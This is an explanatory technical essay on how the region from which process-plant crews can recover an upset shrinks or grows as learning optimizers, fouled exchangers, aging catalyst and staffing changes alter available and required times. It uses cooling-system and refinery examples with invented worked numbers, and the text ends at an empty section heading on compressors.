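# How the region from which operators can recover a plant shifts as optimizers, equipment and crews change

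## What the recoverable region is, and what can move it

Process plants, such as oil refineries, ammonia works and polymer plants, turn raw materials into products by passing them through reactors, furnaces, distillation columns and the piping between them. Control room operators watch temperatures, pressures, flows and levels on screens and adjust valves, pumps and heaters remotely. Field operators work among the equipment, where they turn valves that have no remote drive and report leaks and noises that instruments don't detect.

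Most minute-to-minute adjustment is automatic. A basic control loop holds one measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. For example, a loop on reactor temperature opens a cooling valve a little further when the reactor runs warm. A large plant has thousands of such loops. Engineers often install advanced process control (APC) above them, an established layer of multivariable control that moves many valves and setpoints together and makes many of the moves operators used to make. An optimizer is software that chooses a plant's setpoints or control moves to improve an economic or energy objective, using a model's equations or patterns learned from data.

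That data comes from the historian, the database that stores a plant's past measurements and control moves. MITRE's reference entry *Data Historian* also lists events, alerts and alarms among the contents. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2017) estimates that a hundred wireless transmitters, each reporting every six seconds, can send a historian tens of thousands of data points an hour.

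The recoverable region is the set of states from which the present crew, with the present equipment, can bring the plant to a safe condition in time. It shifts as equipment ages and as people learn, forget and leave. An optimizer can make money by holding the plant in a state its crew would not have chosen, such as one nearer a temperature limit or with less cooling in reserve. If the optimizer then trips, or makes a bad move because of a faulty sensor, people must bring the plant back from that state.

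### Why people still have to take over

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The rest includes taking over in abnormal conditions, which requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find out what has failed and choose between shutdown and recovery. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic system may control the process like an inexperienced one. Operators who make the process oscillate will also struggle to tell whether the fault or their own adjustments are the cause.

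Diagnosis also requires knowing what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act at once on a plant that software has been running hasn't had that time. Automation can also hide a slow failure, because a controller that keeps compensating for it holds the measurement steady, and no trend appears until the failure is beyond control.

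Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and offered no new measurements, so her paper supports the claim that takeover needs both abilities much better than it supports any figure for how quickly they fade. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap, and only an automatic response is fast enough where a failure runs its course within seconds. A crew therefore matters for processes that somebody must stabilize because stopping them is complicated or expensive, and for disturbances that take minutes or longer to get out of hand.

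### Available time and required time

Whether a crew can deal with such a disturbance depends on two times. Available time runs from the start of the disturbance to the moment when no action by the crew can still recover the plant. Required time is the time the crew needs to notice, diagnose and correct the disturbance. The recoverable region at time t is then

R(t) = { x : available time(x, t) > required time(x, t), and the plant can still reach a safe end state from x }

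where x is the plant's state: its temperatures, pressures, levels, compositions and valve positions. Both times also depend on what has gone wrong, so a region always belongs to a stated list of disturbances. A crew may be able to recover a state after losing the optimizer and not after losing a cooling pump.

Equipment mainly sets the available time and the crew mainly sets the required time, though a sticking valve or a long walk to a hand valve can also add to the required time. In *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, Brabazon and Conlin (2001) built a method for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for comparing the two times in each scenario. One question is whether the control-room operator's longest absence from the room exceeds the shortest time in which an unrecoverable scenario can develop. If it does, the site has to show that an alarm,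 a pager or a colleague will reliably pick up the problem in the meantime.

The recoverable region also depends on which safe end state is chosen. After a trip, a team that has lost members may have to shut down a plant it would once have returned to normal running. Brabazon and Conlin had only anecdotal evidence of this, but the possibility is enough to show that a plant has more than one recoverable region. The smaller team can return the plant to production from fewer states than before, but it may still be able to reach a safe shutdown from all the same states.

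The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) counts available time from the cue that prompts the operators to act. It concerns work outside the control room after a fire, where the fire itself is often a sufficient cue. Under an optimizer the cue can come late, for the reason Bainbridge gave, and counting from the cue leaves out the minutes lost before it. The definition above therefore counts from the disturbance, so the time the crew takes to notice the problem counts against the time available.

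The guide's distinction between feasible and reliable actions also applies here. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it within the available time, even if only one attempt in three succeeds. It is reliable only if different crews, under somewhat varying conditions, complete it with a high success rate. The NRC wants extra time beyond that shown in a demonstration, to cover locked doors, stiff handwheels, stress and the ordinary differences between crews. A recoverable region drawn from the best crew's best run would be too large. The required time has to be one that any of the plant's crews can meet, and it has to be maintained. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking such times.

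Control engineers use "recoverable" similarly for machines that no person supervises. In a Simplex architecture, an unverified high-performance controller runs the machine while a verified fallback controller stands by, and a decision module switches to the fallback when necessary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) defines the recoverable region as the states in which the fallback can take over and still guarantee safety. This region is only part of the set of admissible states, which are those that break no limit, because a physical system has inertia and the fallback needs time to act, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. A common switching rule shrinks the region by the farthest the state can move in one time step. For a digital controller, the step is usually a fraction of a second. For a crew, the corresponding step is the whole required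 time, often many minutes, so people need a far wider margin than software does. Engineers can also verify a fallback controller once and install it everywhere, but the crew changes from shift to shift.

### Illustration: a reactor that heats itself

The numbers in this example are invented. A reactor produces heat, and it produces more as it gets hotter. Its temperature has risen by d0 above the setpoint, and without correction the deviation grows as

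d(t) = d0 · exp(t/τ)

where τ is the time in which the deviation multiplies by about 2.7. Full cooling pulls the temperature down at a fixed rate c, so the deviation then changes at the rate d/τ − c. That rate is negative only while d is smaller than c·τ. Call this threshold dmax. Above it the reaction adds heat faster than the cooling can remove it, whatever the crew does. Available time is the time the deviation takes to grow from d0 to dmax:

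available time = τ · ln(dmax/d0)

With τ = 10 min, d0 = 2 K and dmax = 12 K (so c = 1.2 K/min), the available time is 10 × ln 6, or 17.9 min. A practiced crew that needs 10 min to get full cooling running has 7.9 min to spare. After those 10 min the deviation has reached 5.4 K, and the cooling takes another 6 min to remove it. A crew that needed 17 min would also succeed, but the deviation would have reached 10.9 K, and the cooling would take about 24 min to remove it.

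Solving the same formula for the starting deviation gives the recoverable region. A crew that needs 10 min can recover the reactor from any deviation below 12 × exp(−10/10) = 4.4 K. If the deviation starts between 4.4 K and 12 K, the equipment could still recover the reactor, but this crew would act too late.

Late detection quickly reduces the margin. If the first sign is an alarm at 4 K, 6.9 min have already passed, and a crew that needs 10 min from the alarm has one minute to spare. The operating point matters even more. If an optimizer moves the reactor to a hotter, more concentrated condition in which τ is 5 min, the same cooling gives a dmax of only 6 K, because dmax is c·τ, and the available time from 2 K drops to 5.5 min. The same crew with the same cooler can no longer recover the reactor. Fouling also lowers dmax, and faded skill lengthens the 10 min the crew needs.

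The formula leaves out the delays, interacting temperatures and relief systems of real reactors, and many disturbances in real plants level off by themselves. It still gets the general behavior right. In a lecture on unstable plants, Stein (2003) stressed that feedback can stabilize such plants only locally, within some distance of their operating point, and that faster divergence makes control harder. He gave the example of balancing a broomstick on end. A shorter stick falls faster, and he calculated that balancing it becomes sharply harder for a person when the stick is shorter than about a foot and a half.

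### Region, envelope and support

No screen in the control room displays the recoverable region. The optimizer works within the envelope, the written limits on where it may operate. A model learned from data has a support, the operating conditions that the historian's data cover well enough for the model to be trusted. These three regions are easy to confuse because they overlap almost entirely when the plant is running well.

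Suppose that three years ago, when the cooler was clean and the crew was experienced, engineers set the envelope to let an optimizer run a reactor up to 190 °C. If today's crew would need 20 minutes to recover the plant from 188 °C and has only 15, the plant at 188 °C is inside its envelope but outside the recoverable region.

Suppose the optimizer has held 185 °C at a high feed rate for two months without an upset. The historian has many records of that state, so it lies within the support of the data. But because there were no upsets, those records contain no example of a crew bringing the plant back by hand. If manual recovery would take longer than the state allows, the state is outside the recoverable region, and the data don't show this.

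Conversely, a crew may be able to recover the plant from a state where the model should not be used to make predictions. For example, the crew may pass through a low-load state at every start-up and know exactly how to get out of it, while the historian holds only a few hours of data from that state per year.

The sets also change in different ways. The support grows as operation adds data, although time at a familiar operating point adds little coverage, and old data may describe a plant that has since changed. The envelope changes only when someone revises it. The recoverable region grows or shrinks daily, mostly without anyone noticing.

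Even designers of fully automatic systems rarely know the true region. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) distinguishes the actual region, usually unknown, from the estimated one that the switching logic uses. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe software that assembles the estimated region for the current context while the machine runs, using pieces certified in advance. They tested it on a mobile robot following a path, with a fallback that was an algorithm with known equations. There are no such equations for a shift crew, so a plant has to rely on recovery evidence, meaning a dated record that a named crew brought the plant, or a faithful simulator, back from a given state without the optimizer.

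Changes in the crew are probably the easiest to miss. Process-safety rules require management of change, a formal review before anyone alters a plant, its procedures or its technology. In HSE's experience, companies often analyze and control organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to the plant, which has weakened their defenses against major accidents, sometimes with fatal results. For example, a company that reviews the installation of a new pump may not review the retirement of the only operator who has restarted the unit by hand.

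The recoverable region can move over very different timescales, depending on the cause. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude, and those for equipment vary widely between processes.

| Cause | Direction | Speed | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling of cooling surfaces | Narrows: less available time | Weeks to months | Largely, by cleaning |
| Catalyst aging | Usually narrows, as the plant runs hotter to hold output | Months to years | Partly by regeneration, fully by replacement |
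| Wear of valves, pumps and sensors | Narrows: less available time, more required time | Gradual, then sudden at failure | Yes, by repair |
| Added cooling or faster valves | Widens: more available time | At once, on commissioning | Lasts until the equipment degrades |
| Recovery practice, on the plant or a simulator | Widens: less required time | Days to weeks | Fades without use |
| Disuse of skill under APC or an optimizer | Narrows: more required time | Months to years | Yes, with practice |
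| Departure of experienced staff | Narrows: more required time | At once | Slowly, as successors gain experience |
| Fewer people on shift | Narrows; may leave shutdown as the only safe end state | At once | Yes, by restoring posts or redesigning the work |
| Operator out of touch with the plant's current state | Narrows: more required time | Within a shift | Yes, in roughly 15 to 30 minutes of attention |

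## How an optimizer's own operation fills the record and shifts the operating point

An optimizer that learns from the historian also adds records of its own operation to it, and these go into fitting the next version of the model. After a year, the newest data mostly describe states the optimizer chose rather than those the crew used to run.

### The loop, step by step

The best-documented example comes from the cooling of buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, described software called BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google tested with the building-controls company Trane on two chiller plants. A chiller plant makes the cold water for a building's air conditioning. BCOOLER used reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves its choices by observing the results of earlier ones. The loop had five steps:

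1. Every five minutes BCOOLER took in 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a combination of 12 setpoints and equipment choices. All of them lay within fixed limits on the actions themselves.
2. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, predicted the energy use and the constrained temperatures, flows and pressures that would follow. Such networks tend to agree where the data are plentiful and to disagree where they are thin, so the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.
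3. BCOOLER discarded every action for which μ + σ > u, where μ is the average prediction for a constrained measurement, σ is the spread and u is the upper limit.
4. It usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 percent of cases it explored instead, choosing at random among promising actions with a bonus for uncertainty.
5. The results went into the record, at about 300 samples a day, and the system retrained the networks daily on everything collected so far.

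Step 3 allows the software to operate closer to a limit as data accumulate. Suppose the limit on the supply water is 45 °F, and the networks predict 44.2 °F for some action with a spread of 1.2 °F (the predictions are invented). The sum is 45.4 °F, so BCOOLER rejects the action. After the plant has run near those conditions for a week, the spread has fallen to 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.7 °F, and the same action passes. The limit hasn't changed, but the optimizer may now run closer to it. This is self-expanding support, which grows because the optimizer's own operation adds the data that allow it to go further.

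The growth stops at the written limits, which only people can change. Luo and colleagues regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the older rule-based controller, and several times found the older one taking actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. They then worked with Trane to relax the constraints. The facility managers had never had to write down their limits so rigorously before. Their first list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements, and was sometimes so tight that it ruled out every action.

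BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits only to the extent that its predictions were accurate. Some formal algorithms for expanding a safe set provide a guarantee of this, under their own assumptions.

### Google's data centers

BCOOLER descended from a system that Google used to control cooling in its data centers. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes that system's early history. At first, from 2016, the software only made recommendations. Operators reported that they had learned some better practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google then let the software act directly. The software calculated its confidence in each possible action and eliminated those with low confidence. The local control system then checked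 the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

Google restricted the system to a narrower operating regime than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. According to the company, the improvement in cooling efficiency over the historical baseline still rose from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attributed the rise to the additional data and announced that Google would expand the boundaries as the technology matured. The company therefore expected the operating point to shift both as data accumulated within the boundaries and as people widened them.

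The strategies surprised even the operators. One of them, Dan Fuenffinger, called it amazing that the software had learned to exploit winter weather by producing colder water than normal. BCOOLER later similarly chose colder condenser water than the fixed setpoint in the old rules. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers saved more than the towers added. An operator's surprise shows that the plant has entered a state outside the operator's experience, though not that the state is dangerous.

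It is hard to tell how much of Google's gain came from the loop. The company compared a trailing twelve-month average with the period before the software took control, and seasons and software versions can change over that time. Luo and colleagues also saw savings grow during their trials, but couldn't separate three possible explanations: a better model from more data, software fixes made along the way, and autumn weather that left more room to optimize.

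Their comparison with the old controller is more convincing. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rules, and the researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER saved 9 percent at one site and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two live field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. The survey doesn't treat the data-center system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to it. Whether the system counts as reinforcement learning matters little for the recoverable region, because any controller whose model is refitted to its own operation goes through the same loop.

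Both cooling systems also had a complete set of automatic rules to fall back on, which many process units lack. The rules took over when an operator switched the software off or when the software broke a constraint by too much. People decided when to hand back control, but they didn't have to run the cooling by hand.

### Learned control in process plants

A distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, had no such rules to return to. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its owner, ENEOS Materials, had failed to automate two important valves with either basic loops or APC, so operators moved them by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from the Japanese automation company that supplied the software, describes how reinforcement learning took over both valves for 35 days in early 2022 and then stayed in use. One employee said that if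 things went wrong, the plant could simply return to normal operation, which for these valves had meant manual control.

Newer deployments continue in the same direction. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its software agents were directly controlling acid gas removal, which uses an amine solvent to clean the gas, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform it had demonstrated at Borouge International's Ruwais petrochemical site in Abu Dhabi. Evonik, a German chemicals company, reports that its Oxeno business uses a system called COMPAS in Marl and Antwerp. Everything in the table is a company's own claim.

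| Deployment | What the software does | How it was trained | Retraining on plant data | Claimed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokogawa, Yokkaichi | Moves two valves directly | On a simulator, then refined with plant data and staff knowledge | New version in April 2022, another in preparation | 40% less steam |
| Yokogawa, Fadhili | Controls acid gas removal directly | On a simulator, then introduced in three phases | None reported | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power; evaluation continues |
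| Honeywell, Ruwais | Recommends and takes actions to head off abnormal situations | No details given | None reported | Predictions 5–10 minutes before alarms, on average, in several pilots |
| Evonik, Marl and Antwerp | Recommends operating points; operators decide | On more than a million simulated scenarios | None reported | About 6% less steam per unit of 1-butene |

The only reported case of a model being revised after it had run a plant is Yokkaichi, where people made the revision. ENEOS sent Yokogawa analyses of its data, and Yokogawa used them, together with information on how the software had behaved, to build the version that started after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) also advertised that the same model could remain in use after modifications made during a routine shutdown, though the two statements may refer to different shutdowns. The public evidence for a model that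 retrains itself every day on its own operation comes from cooling systems. Companies have disclosed nothing comparable for chemical plants.

Training an optimizer on a simulator is another, faster way to move a plant into unfamiliar states, because the software can recommend a state the plant has never been in on its first day of use. Evonik explains that it trained COMPAS on simulations because historical data capture only a fraction of the possible plant states. The company checked the underlying simulation against real operating data, but the scenarios go far beyond those data. Evonik aims to find the points where the product just meets its specification for the least energy, in plants that people have traditionally run with a safety margin on quality. Giving up that margin can also reduce the separate margin for recovery, for example if the column then has less spare reflux or heat when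 the feed changes.

The companies report more about operators' workload than about their ability to take over. During the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the software, because it was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later became comfortable with it, and staff say people gain know-how by watching it. Yokogawa reports a significant drop in manual interventions at Fadhili. Honeywell presents its platform as a way to let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and to give each operator a larger area of responsibility. At Evonik the operator makes the final decision, so crews at least move the plant to a new operating point themselves.

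Earlier warnings, which Honeywell claims to provide, could widen the recoverable region. An operator who hears of a problem five minutes before the alarm needs less time to notice it, so the required time falls by that amount. This only helps if the warning reaches a person who can use it. If an agent deals with the problem and then trips, the operator starts late and on a plant the agent has already been adjusting. The evidence is also thin so far. Indian Chemical News (2026) reported that trials in a live production environment at Ruwais showed the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, and Borouge calls the project a proof of concept.

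### When the optimizer stays in one place

Once an optimizer has found a good operating point, it tends to keep the plant there. Thousands of new records then describe nearly the same state, while the records of other states get older.

Luo and colleagues ran into this problem before BCOOLER had controlled anything. They had just under a year of data from the rule-based controller, which always responded to the same conditions in the same way and left many settings unchanged throughout. A model trained on these data predicted well by the usual measure of error, but when the researchers varied the actions and checked how its predictions changed, they found that it often ignored the actions. It had learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone, because nothing else in the data had varied. Even after they redesigned the model, it could not learn how the number of condenser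 pumps affected energy use. They eventually discarded the old controller's data, which was about ten times larger than BCOOLER's, and trained only on BCOOLER's more varied record.

Control engineers have studied this effect since long before neural networks ran plants. An adaptive controller keeps estimating the properties of the plant while it runs, and adjusts itself to the estimates. The estimates are reliable only if the inputs vary enough, a condition called persistent excitation. In the notation of Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, the plant's output is

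y = wᵀθ

where w is the list of measured inputs and θ the list of unknown coefficients. The inputs are persistently exciting if, over every time window of some fixed length T,

∫ w wᵀ dt ≥ δ·I

for some positive number δ, where I is the identity matrix. In words, the inputs must keep moving in every direction. If they stay put, the data reveal only one combination of the coefficients, and the individual values can be anything that gives the same total.

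An invented example shows the consequence for a crew. A reactor runs hotter than its feed by

y = a·F − b·C

where F is the feed rate and C the coolant flow. At first a is 3 and b is 2. The optimizer holds F at 10 and C at 5, so y is 30 − 10 = 20 K. Over the following months fouling weakens the cooling and b falls to 1.6. Meanwhile the catalyst ages, the reaction gives off less heat, and a falls to 2.8. The reading is now 28 − 8, which is still 20 K. The model's prediction error is zero, so it keeps its old coefficients. Then an upset comes and someone raises the coolant flow from 5 to 15. The model predicts 20 K of cooling and the plant delivers 16 K.

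Tsakalis describes an estimator in this condition as "blind" to the drift. When the inputs change direction, the accumulated error appears all at once, as a burst. He proved that the worst-case size of the burst depends on how far the coefficients could have drifted and how large the inputs are. Slower drift doesn't make the worst burst smaller, but it does require a longer quiet period beforehand. A plant that fouls slowly and runs steadily for a year fits these conditions rather well.

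Anderson had described such bursts in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), which showed that they could occur with several widely known algorithms. Espana and Praly (1993) report that he attributed bursts in systems with random disturbances to reference signals that don't excite the system persistently. Anderson's remedy was to feed in signals that contain many frequencies. BCOOLER's exploratory actions serve much the same purpose. On a chemical plant, each deliberate variation of either kind is a small disturbance, and operators and quality managers prefer a steady plant. The staff at Yokkaichi hope to tighten control of the column level from plus or minus 5 percent to about 2 percent. That would make the column easier to run, but each hour of data would contain less information about how it responds.

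The theorems on bursting describe the worst case for particular estimators for linear systems. They don't cover a neural network retrained on all past data, but the underlying difficulty still applies to it, because no fitting method can separate the effects of two causes that have never varied independently.

Keeping all the old data also has a drawback, because records from before a change in the plant or its controls describe a somewhat different plant. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale, biofilm and dirt build up on their heat exchangers, and recover at once after cleaning. Sensors drift and then jump when technicians recalibrate them. During the trials, engineers also changed the controller that passed BCOOLER's commands to the equipment several times. Ten networks trained on the old records may agree closely about a state the plant last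 visited two years ago, when the exchanger was clean. The low spread would then reflect how plentiful the old data were, and the support would look larger than it is.

### Moves that happen overnight

The shifts described so far are gradual, but an optimizer can also move the plant a long way in a few hours, because a slight change in the model, the objective or a price can make the best operating point jump.

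In another example with invented numbers, a plant can make the same amount of product in two ways. At point A, the reactor runs at 180 °C and the recycle stream needs 30 tonnes of steam an hour. At point B, it runs at 188 °C and needs 20 tonnes, but the extra heat shortens the catalyst's life, which costs €240 an hour. With steam at €23 a tonne, A costs €690 an hour and B costs €700. With steam at €25, A costs €750 and B costs €740. If costs vary linearly between the two points, no point between them is ever cheaper than both. The optimizer therefore responds to a €2 rise in the steam price by raising the reactor temperature 8 °C, to save €10 an hour.

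The crew may have years of experience at 180 °C and none at 188 °C. They know how quickly the temperature rises at the old point when cooling weakens, which alarm comes first and how far to open the valve. The hotter point may also leave them much less time, as in the earlier example of the self-heating reactor. The operating point has moved, possibly out of the recoverable region, while the region itself has stayed the same because the crew and equipment haven't changed.

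Engineers often limit how far an optimizer may move a plant's settings in one step. BCOOLER, for instance, drew most of its candidate settings from near the previous ones. Such a limit gives the crew time to anticipate the change, but the plant still reaches the same operating point if nothing else restrains the optimizer.

Like a new price, retraining can switch the optimizer's choice from A to B, because even a slightly different estimate of the steam saved would be enough. With BCOOLER this could happen daily, because each day's data produced a new policy. At Yokkaichi a new version arrived after a shutdown, so the crew could at least know when the change had happened.

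Maintenance can move the operating point too. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the common supply pipe, where the water was limited to 45 °F. BCOOLER correctly learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F in the pipe. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would deliver water at 47 °F, above the limit, until retraining or an operator corrected it. The technician could not have known this from the work order.

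### What a logged hour proves

If the historian shows that a reactor ran at 188 °C for an hour one night in March, this proves that the controller and equipment in use that night held the reactor in that state.

A state that is steady under one controller may not be steady under another. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) draws several lessons from the field's setbacks, including that a model identified from a running plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. Changing the controller can therefore make the system unstable even when the model fitted the old data well. When a crew takes over by hand, the controller changes greatly. At Yokkaichi, an operator could not work both valves at once, so software that corrects two valves together every few minutes may hold a column steady where an operator would not.

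The equipment and the date matter because in September the same setpoint may be run with a dirtier exchanger, warmer cooling water and a different crew.

More quiet hours add little evidence about whether the crew could recover the reactor after a serious disturbance. If such disturbances strike once a year on average, the chance of getting through two months without one is exp(−2/12), or about 85 percent, whether or not the crew could have recovered the reactor.

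A handover is better evidence about recovery than an hour of uneventful operation, because another controller has to cope with the state the optimizer left behind. The BCOOLER trials produced dozens of handovers at each site, as control switched back to the automatic rules every other day. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch from their analysis so that one controller's energy use wouldn't be attributed to the other. That was right for measuring savings, but a study of how well the plant recovers from the optimizer's states would start with those two hours. These were planned handovers to automatic rules, though, so they aren't evidence that a crew could recover the plant by hand after a trip.

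## How fouling, catalyst aging and wear narrow the region

Operators recover a plant by opening a cooling valve, cutting the heat, reducing the feed or closing the valves between sections of the plant. All of these actions rely on equipment that weakens in service. The plant can run normally for months or years as the equipment weakens, because normal operation needs only part of the equipment's capacity.

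### Fouled heat exchangers

A heat exchanger moves heat from one fluid to another through a metal wall, usually the walls of many tubes. The heat it moves per second is

Q = U · A · ΔT

where A is the area of the wall, ΔT the mean temperature difference between the fluids and U the overall heat-transfer coefficient. The inverse, 1/U, is the total resistance to heat flow. Chemical Processing's *Heat Exchanger* (2021) writes it as a sum of five terms: the wall, a film of fluid on each side of it, and a layer of deposit on each side. Engineers call the deposits fouling, and the resistance they add is

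R_f = 1/U − 1/U_clean

According to the encyclopedia Thermopedia, deposits conduct heat so much worse than metal that even a thin layer noticeably reduces heat transfer. Their rough surface stirs the fluid, which improves heat transfer a little, but usually not enough to offset the insulation.

Suppose the self-heating reactor from the earlier example has a cooler with an area of 50 m², a clean U of 600 W/m²K, and a temperature difference of 50 K at full coolant flow. The clean cooler can remove at most 1.5 MW. Normal operation takes 1 MW, leaving a reserve of 0.5 MW that lowers the temperature by 1.2 K/min when the crew opens the cooling valve fully. Suppose also that fouling adds 0.00006 m²K/W of resistance every month, while the crew still needs 10 minutes to get full cooling running. All the numbers are invented.

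| Months since cleaning | U (W/m²K) | Reserve cooling (MW) | Cooling capacity in normal use | Available time from a 2 K deviation | Largest deviation the crew can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.50 | 67% | 17.9 min | 4.4 K |
| 2 | 560 | 0.40 | 71% | 15.7 min | 3.5 K |
| 4 | 524 | 0.31 | 76% | 13.2 min | 2.7 K |
| 6 | 493 | 0.23 | 81% | 10.3 min | 2.1 K |

After six months U has fallen by 18 percent, but the reserve has fallen by more than half because normal operation still takes 1 MW. About a week later the crew can no longer recover the reactor from a 2 K deviation, even though the displayed reactor temperature has stayed at its setpoint throughout.

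*Cleaning Schedule Optimization of Heat Exchanger Networks Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (2015) notes that deposits also narrow the passages, which raises the pressure drop. A coolant pump may then deliver less water when the valve is fully open, a further loss that the example leaves out.

How quickly the reserve disappears depends on the fluids and the operating conditions. Engineers usually fit the fouling record with either a straight line or a curve that levels off. The curve comes from a balance between deposition at a steady rate m and removal in proportion to the deposit:

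dR_f/dt = m − ψ·R_f

The average fouling resistance levels off at m/ψ. Casolo (2026), in *Classical heat exchanger fouling-resistance laws as first-moment identities of additive stochastic deposition*, proved that many different mechanisms produce the same average curve, so the shape of the record doesn't reveal what is happening on the surface. This matters little for planning when the cleaning limit is many readings away, because the forecast then depends almost entirely on the average rate and its uncertainty.

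Casolo's result assumes steady operating conditions, and an optimizer changes them. In the classical model for particles, m is proportional to the fluid velocity and ψ to its square, so the plateau is inversely proportional to velocity. In that model, an optimizer that halved the water velocity to save pumping power would double the fouling resistance at which the exchanger settles. Engineers would have to compare fouling curves from several velocities to find out whether a real exchanger behaves this way.

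Cleaning restores most of an exchanger's lost capacity. Plants have reasons to put it off, because they must pay for labor, materials and waste disposal and take the exchanger out of service.

### Aging catalyst and hotter reactors

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed, but it loses activity as carbon deposits called coke cover it and metals from the feed clog its pores. A common example is the hydrotreater, a refinery unit that removes sulfur from diesel by reacting it with hydrogen under pressure. Less active catalyst would leave more sulfur in the diesel, so operators raise the temperature to keep the reaction going at the same rate. That rate is proportional to

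a · exp(−E / (R_g·T))

where a is the activity (1 for fresh catalyst), E the activation energy, R_g the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. With an invented E of 120 kJ/mol, a reactor that starts at 360 °C has to run at about 380 °C by the time the activity has halved.

Refiners call the two ends of this climb the start-of-run and end-of-run temperatures. Published pairs are hard to find. In a 2021 forum thread, *catalyst average temperature required after commissioning*, an engineer gives reactor inlet temperatures of 373 at the start and 404 at the end, presumably in °C. In the refining trade magazine PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025), an article promoting a catalyst treatment plots average bed temperatures over 500 days on a scale from 550 to 730, presumably in °F (roughly 290 to 390 °C). These are only two examples, and the right values for a unit depend on its feed and catalyst.

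The rate at which the required temperature rises is better documented. According to PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025), it has exceeded 1 °C a month in some commercial units, which can shorten a run by several months. At exactly 1 °C a month, the 31 °C in the forum example would last about two and a half years. That fits the replacement cycle of two to five years given for such catalysts in Dyke's *Hydroprocessing catalyst reload and restart best practices*. However, an article in PTQ's *Q2 2025 Issue* (2025) describes an S-shaped curve for diesel hydrotreaters, with fast deactivation at first, a long steady phase, and a steep loss at the end of the cycle. The temperature therefore rises fast again when it is closest to its limit.

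Hot steel loses strength, and hot hydrogen can attack it, so designers set a maximum temperature for the reactor vessel and its piping. Suppose that maximum is 420 °C and a loss of cooling gas heats the catalyst bed by 4 °C a minute. Early in the run, when the reactor is at 360 °C, it reaches the limit in 15 minutes. Late in the run, at 400 °C, it takes 5. Operators can still cut the furnace and inject cold hydrogen between the beds, and both actions work as well as before. But a crew that needs 10 minutes to do this can keep the reactor below the limit only early in the run.

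An older, hotter reactor is not necessarily closer to thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up a reaction that releases still more heat. The higher temperature only makes up for lost catalyst activity, so the main reaction releases about as much heat as it did at the start. In the example above, one extra degree also speeds it up slightly less (3.4 percent instead of 3.6). The danger grows through reactions that don't need the catalyst, such as thermal cracking, in which large molecules break up and the fragments react with hydrogen and release heat. If the activation energy for cracking were 220 kJ/mol, it would go about 3.6 times as fast at 380 °C as at 360 °C.

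An optimizer can also speed up the aging. Oil & Gas Journal's *Refiners suffer penalties when overtreating diesel* describes a refinery that can process 5 percent more feed at a margin of $5 a barrel. The extra feed shortens the run, but the added revenue offsets the lost catalyst life. A presentation to AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, described a similar effect from recycling less hydrogen. Operators must raise the temperature to compensate, which fouls the catalyst faster and shortens the cycle. Either choice may be profitable, but both bring forward the date when the crew no longer has enough time to recover the plant.

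Burning off the coke restores part of the catalyst's activity, and replacing the catalyst restores all of it. But restarting with fresh catalyst carries a risk, because the top beds, which gradually stopped working over the previous run, may suddenly release much more heat. According to AFPM guidance on avoiding local hydrogen shortages and coking, many units are especially vulnerable in the first month for this reason. The crew's feel for the reactor is also out of date, because their recent experience is with old catalyst.

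### Compressors and surge

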